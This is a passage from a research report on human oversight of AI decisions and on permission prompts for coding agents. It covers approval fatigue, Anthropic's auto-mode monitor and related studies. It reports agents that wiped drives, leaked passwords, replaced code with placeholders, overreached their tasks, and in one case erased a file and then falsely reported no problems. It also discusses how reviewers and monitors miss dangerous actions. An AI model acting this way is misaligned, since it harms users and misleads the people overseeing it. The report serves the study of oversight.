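In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

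One group decided alone. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

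Gaudeul and colleagues therefore found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than the automation bias one might have expected. Participants ignored much of the advice, but this did not prevent discrimination. When participants decided alone, they favoured women. With the fair AI's advice that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI's advice they discriminated against women and Italians. Advice that people follow only loosely can still cause discrimination if it always favours the same group. To provide useful oversight, participants needed to reject bad advice more often than good advice, and they didn't, even when warned.

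The experiment gave them little reason to. It paid them for picking strong performers but not for being fair, so it can't show what they would have done with a stake in fairness. Real lenders may not be so different, however. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. The Commission's researchers concluded in a public summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

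### The case for keeping people in charge

Green accepts that human discretion has value. The best argument for it is that rules and training data are based on past cases, and some applicants will not resemble any of them. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable when an application is ambiguous. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their procedures and machines would work without people who adapt. But discretion also lets people act on their prejudices. Gaudeul's participants thought they could judge an applicant's individual situation better than the AI, and they also overruled the fair AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences.

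A second argument for human oversight holds even if people are no better than machines at finding errors. Somebody refused a loan may want to appeal to a person who can listen, give reasons and change the decision. *Better together* lists accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination among the aims of human oversight. In a court or a welfare office, the law also gives authority to particular people, who must answer for how they use it. This argument supports a right of appeal more clearly than it supports routine review of every recommendation. A person who appeals brings new information and a specific complaint, so the official has more to work with than an overseer looking for an error nobody has pointed out.

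Defenders of human oversight also object to judging it by its worst form. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that oversight fails easily and that bad designs give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose making oversight a proper job, in which an organisation picks particular people, trains them and gives them time, information and the ability to intervene. This is very different from expecting an employee to spot a phishing email while doing other work.

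They would also divide the work. In their hospital example, a radiologist checks the AI's reading of a patient's scan, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for a decline in the system's performance over time. This could help with the problem in the hiring experiment, because an analyst with a year of recommendations can tell whether the AI favours men in general, while a recruiter comparing one man with one woman can't.

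Gaube and colleagues offer a framework but haven't yet shown that organisations which adopt it prevent more harm. Gaudeul's experiment doesn't settle the question either, because its participants, though professionals, had no training as overseers, no feedback on how their earlier choices had turned out and no access to overall results.

### Responsibility without a choice

If oversight is partly meant to make someone answerable for the outcome, it matters whether overseers feel responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people recruited online to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Some chose from six actions, while for others a simulated AI had ruled out the unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one. They could also reject all the options.

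Participants with one option felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. The one-option group was also the only one that decided more accurately, but the human contributed nothing to that accuracy because the one remaining option was correct in all nine scored rounds. Surprisingly, participants with two options did no better than those with six, although the AI had already removed four wrong answers for them.

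In the tenth round, every available action crashed the drone. Participants who had a choice of actions still felt more responsible than those who had none. An overseer can therefore feel responsible because they appear to have a choice, even when they have no real control over the result. The game had no real consequences, but it suggests that an organisation could make its staff feel answerable just by giving them more options.

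Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so couldn't resolve the emergency. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse an AI's recommendation is in much the same position, unless a refusal sends the case to someone with the time and authority to decide it differently.

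## 2025 and 2026: Asking users to approve what AI agents do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps by running commands and using software tools. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, it may search the project, rewrite several files, install software and run the tests. It works with the programmer's access rights, so a mistake can delete the programmer's files or send them to a stranger. The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which shows the user the agent's next action and asks for approval.

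A single task can trigger dozens of requests for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reorganise a program's login code. The result is approval fatigue, in which people lose attention and approve repeated requests without examining them. Bainbridge's plant operators lost attention because almost nothing happened, whereas users of AI agents lose it because the agents ask so often and nearly every request is harmless.

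### A familiar problem in usable security

Several researchers who study these prompts connect them to usable security. Wang and colleagues compare approval fatigue with how people treat browser warnings, and write that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of Android phones in which people paid little attention to the permissions apps requested and often didn't understand them.

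Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) note in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that people accept consent dialogs more readily when they look like familiar boilerplate. They think agents make the problem worse, because the approval prompt may not include the fact a user needs. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file.

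The comparison with the human firewall is this report's, and it fits only partly. A mail filter removes most of the junk before an employee opens the inbox, whereas with basic permission prompts the user has to review almost everything the agent does. An employee can also leave a doubtful email for later, while an agent stops work until the user answers. The agent's user has an easier job in one respect, because most of an agent's requests, unlike phishing emails, don't come from somebody trying to deceive the reader.

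### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of how well people review an agent's actions. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

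The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Requiring approval from both the check and a person would have stopped only 6 more commands than the check alone, 943 instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check blocked 800 commands that a person approved. People caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, well below their overall rate, so those commands seem to have been harder for people too.

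Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to make the check its default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers had none of their own work at risk in the test environment, and people may read more carefully when they do. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, on 10,000 real actions from the company's employees, the version of the check then in use wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

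The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. People who click through quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, which would explain some of the drop. But these weaknesses would have to be enormous to explain the 75-percentage-point gap between the testers and the check.

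### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of carelessness, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no when they get one question about the whole task. They may reject a plan because it is poorly designed, though, so the 39% isn't evidence that they would notice a dangerous one.

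Many users have arranged not to see the prompts, much as employees in the 1990s numbered their passwords so they could get on with their work. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% of users had either turned the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

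The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run a whole session without approvals about 20% of the time, and that experienced users give it more autonomy. They may be tired of the prompts, or they may have good reason to trust the agent by then.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 programmers and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that an agent no longer saves time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

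Most of these programmers still check requests, but they check some more carefully than others. About three-quarters say they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of a limited compliance budget. Their answers probably overstate how careful programmers are, since people tend to overestimate their own care and the researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media. Even those who do read carefully may not recognise a dangerous command.

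### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering 13 products from February 2024 to March 2026. Some reports describe real losses, and others describe attacks that researchers demonstrated or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. Agents had wiped entire drives, replaced working code with placeholders and leaked passwords. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a permanent loss.

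User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision, as when it showed a command that runs a setup script but not what the script would do. A few reports fall under both. Nobody was reading prompts in the 80 cases, so clearer wording could have helped only by persuading users to leave the prompts on.

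Zhong and colleagues blame the technology more often than the user. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software that runs its commands contributed to 218. But public reports can't show how common such damage is. They also leave out cases in which a user read a prompt and refused, because there was no damage to report.

### How many prompts are too many?

If attention runs out, showing people fewer prompts should help, and Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the next 50, they catch 11% on average. Now suppose a filter shows them only ten of the requests and lets the other 90 through. They still catch 17% of the dangerous commands they see, so they match the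 11% average if the ten include the dangerous request about 65% of the time (0.11 / 0.17). Ten requests picked at random would include it 10% of the time, so the filter has to be much better than chance, but it can miss about a third of the dangerous requests without lowering the share that people catch overall.

By the same arithmetic, even a perfect filter would raise the catch rate only to 17%, far below the automated check's rate. People might read more closely if prompts were rare and one in ten was dangerous, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that.

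*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the trade-off in more detail. Its simulated reviewer judges every request correctly up to a capacity of C requests. The chance of a correct judgement then falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. A guard gives each of 125 actions a risk score and sends the reviewer those that score above a threshold.

With a capacity of 50, the safest setting requires approval for 72% of the actions and lets 22% of the dangerous ones through. Requiring approval for every action lets 39% through. With a capacity of 10 or 25, the safest setting requires approval for 64% of the actions. More oversight can therefore make a system less safe, because reviewing harmless requests uses up the attention users need for dangerous ones.

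Turan states that this result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and that nobody has yet fitted the curve to real people. The percentages shouldn't guide anyone's settings either, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases. Two-thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, so a guard that asked about fewer than two-thirds was bound to miss some. Where one request in 100 is dangerous, the best share to ask about is probably far lower. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, while Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

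Someone also has to decide which actions count as dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. It labeled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer, but only 45 as the "cautious" one.

### Rules in advance and clearer prompts

Another way to cut the number of prompts is to let users decide beforehand what the agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

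One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group began by writing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

Writing rules protected participants least. Participants who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, those with the AI model blocked 53.9%, and those who wrote rules blocked about 40%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything.

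It isn't clear why. Participants may have felt protected because they had written some rules, as some of Lain's respondents did after seeing a training page. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable, because an action can go beyond the instructions and still be welcome. For example, all 31 rule-writers who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

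In the second group, an AI filter cut the prompts from 18 to 10 while still referring every overreaching action to the participants. They blocked no more of these actions than people who saw all 18 prompts, which suggests that reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to help people catch overreach. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, though, in which case a filter would help only in longer sessions.

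All three groups did much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, including the recipient or the amount of money, but the sessions were also short and more than a third of the actions were overreaching. Hossain and colleagues tested the content of prompts more directly. In their study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Others saw the user's original instruction, the relevant history and a statement of the action's overall effect, and approved 24.2%.

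The better prompt raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approvals of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. Half a minute is reasonable before an agent sends a company's invoices to an outsider, but 100 such prompts would take most of an hour. The exact figures are uncertain because only 20 volunteers used each version, but informative prompts seem practical only when there are few of them.

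### Replacing the reviewer or supporting the reviewer

Anthropic's remedy is to have an automated check make most of these decisions instead of the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the check as an option in March 2026, and Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

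Some evidence from real use suggests that the check is safer than manual approval. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. The comparison wasn't randomised, so people who used the check may have been doing different work. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

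In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. This supports Wang and colleagues' main argument, that people remain indispensable because only the user knows what the user wants. Instructions are often vague, and a better model can't supply information that nobody gave it. They also argued from industry practice. In April 2026, they found that 15 of 21 products asked for approval as the agent worked, and that none relied on an AI model to judge whether actions matched the user's intent. This second argument was soon outdated, because Claude Code, one of the products they discuss, made an AI check its default four months later. The argument about intent still holds, but it better supports asking users about a plan than asking them about every command in it.

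Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want to fix the overseer's job. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because somebody who spends long periods approving an agent's work loses the skill and attention needed to judge it, much as Bainbridge warned. They add that the agents could get worse too. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired users may teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened. They also observe that rules such as Article 14 list what overseers must be able to do, but barely address whether a person can do it at each decision.

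Some of their remedies are for the companies that build agents. A tool could group related actions into one review, or have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Before a risky step, it could ask the user what assumption the approval rests on. Other remedies are for employers, who could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Employers could also drop output targets that penalise careful reading, and choose overseers who don't benefit from approving the agent's actions.

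Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them, as Anthropic did with its testers. As with simulated phishing, the overseer's score would depend heavily on how hard the errors are to spot. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

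The programme's weakness is that it is mostly untested on AI agents. Its measures come from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and there is no estimate of how many additional dangerous actions an overseer would catch by using them. The proposal acknowledges that people may dislike tools that make them think harder. A hospital or a bank could organise shifts and rotations, but a programmer working alone could not.

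The two camps also agree on more than a reader would expect from their titles. Mitchell and colleagues would use automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. Their grouped reviews resemble the file system built by Zhong and colleagues, which holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them at the end. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, which nobody can undo. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, catching the damage depended on the user's final review.

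For routine commands, the evidence favours the automated check. Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands that the prompts seem to have preserved little skill. Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case about the decisions still left to users, such as high-stakes changes to live systems, which Anthropic recommends that users review themselves. A user who has left everything else to the check will have little recent practice at reviewing, and neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues have measured how well such a user does.
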